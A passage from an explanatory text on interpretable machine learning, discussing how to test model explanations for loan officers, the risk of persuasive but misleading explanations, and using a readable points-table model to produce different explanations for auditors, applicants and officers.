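A more serious danger is that testing can favor explanations people like over ones that help them decide well. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, most people making decisions preferred the explanation that led them to accept more mistakes. A bank that kept whichever screen officers trusted most could gradually end up with a very persuasive screen. It should instead include applications the model gets wrong in its tests, and count how often officers reject the model's wrong outputs and how often they reject its correct ones.

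Even a well-tested explanation does not fix a bad model. Students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study approved a model that relied on race when its explanation left race out, and a designer who tested only for clarity might have chosen that explanation. Somebody has to inspect the model itself, and defenders of readable models are right that this is easier when people can see how the model works.

### Using a readable model in a task-based design

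Some of these designs combine the two approaches. The child-welfare score came from a linear model, so the screen could show each factor's actual contribution to the score. The evidence about house prices came from naive Bayes, the method also used for the hockey and baseball classifier. In both cases, the designers used a model with a simple form and then decided how much of it to show.

The bank could do the same with its points table. An auditor would get the whole table and the data behind it. A refused applicant would get a letter listing the points they lost and the changes that would lead to approval. The officer might see only the score, the two or three largest contributions and a warning when the file contains an unusual combination of details. Such a warning helped people in the apartment experiments. The bank could name the contributions in words that officers already use, because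 Popowski and colleagues found that people predict a model's output best when it uses one familiar idea and applies it as they would.

The bank could produce similar screens and letters from a neural network, but it would have to check that the approximations behind them were faithful and did not contradict one another. The points table avoids this problem because every version comes from the same sum. If the table is accurate enough, it is a good basis for several explanations, but the bank still has to choose which ones to show. If officers decide just as well with the score alone, as the fraud analysts did, the bank can leave the contributions off their screen and still keep them for the auditor and the applicant.
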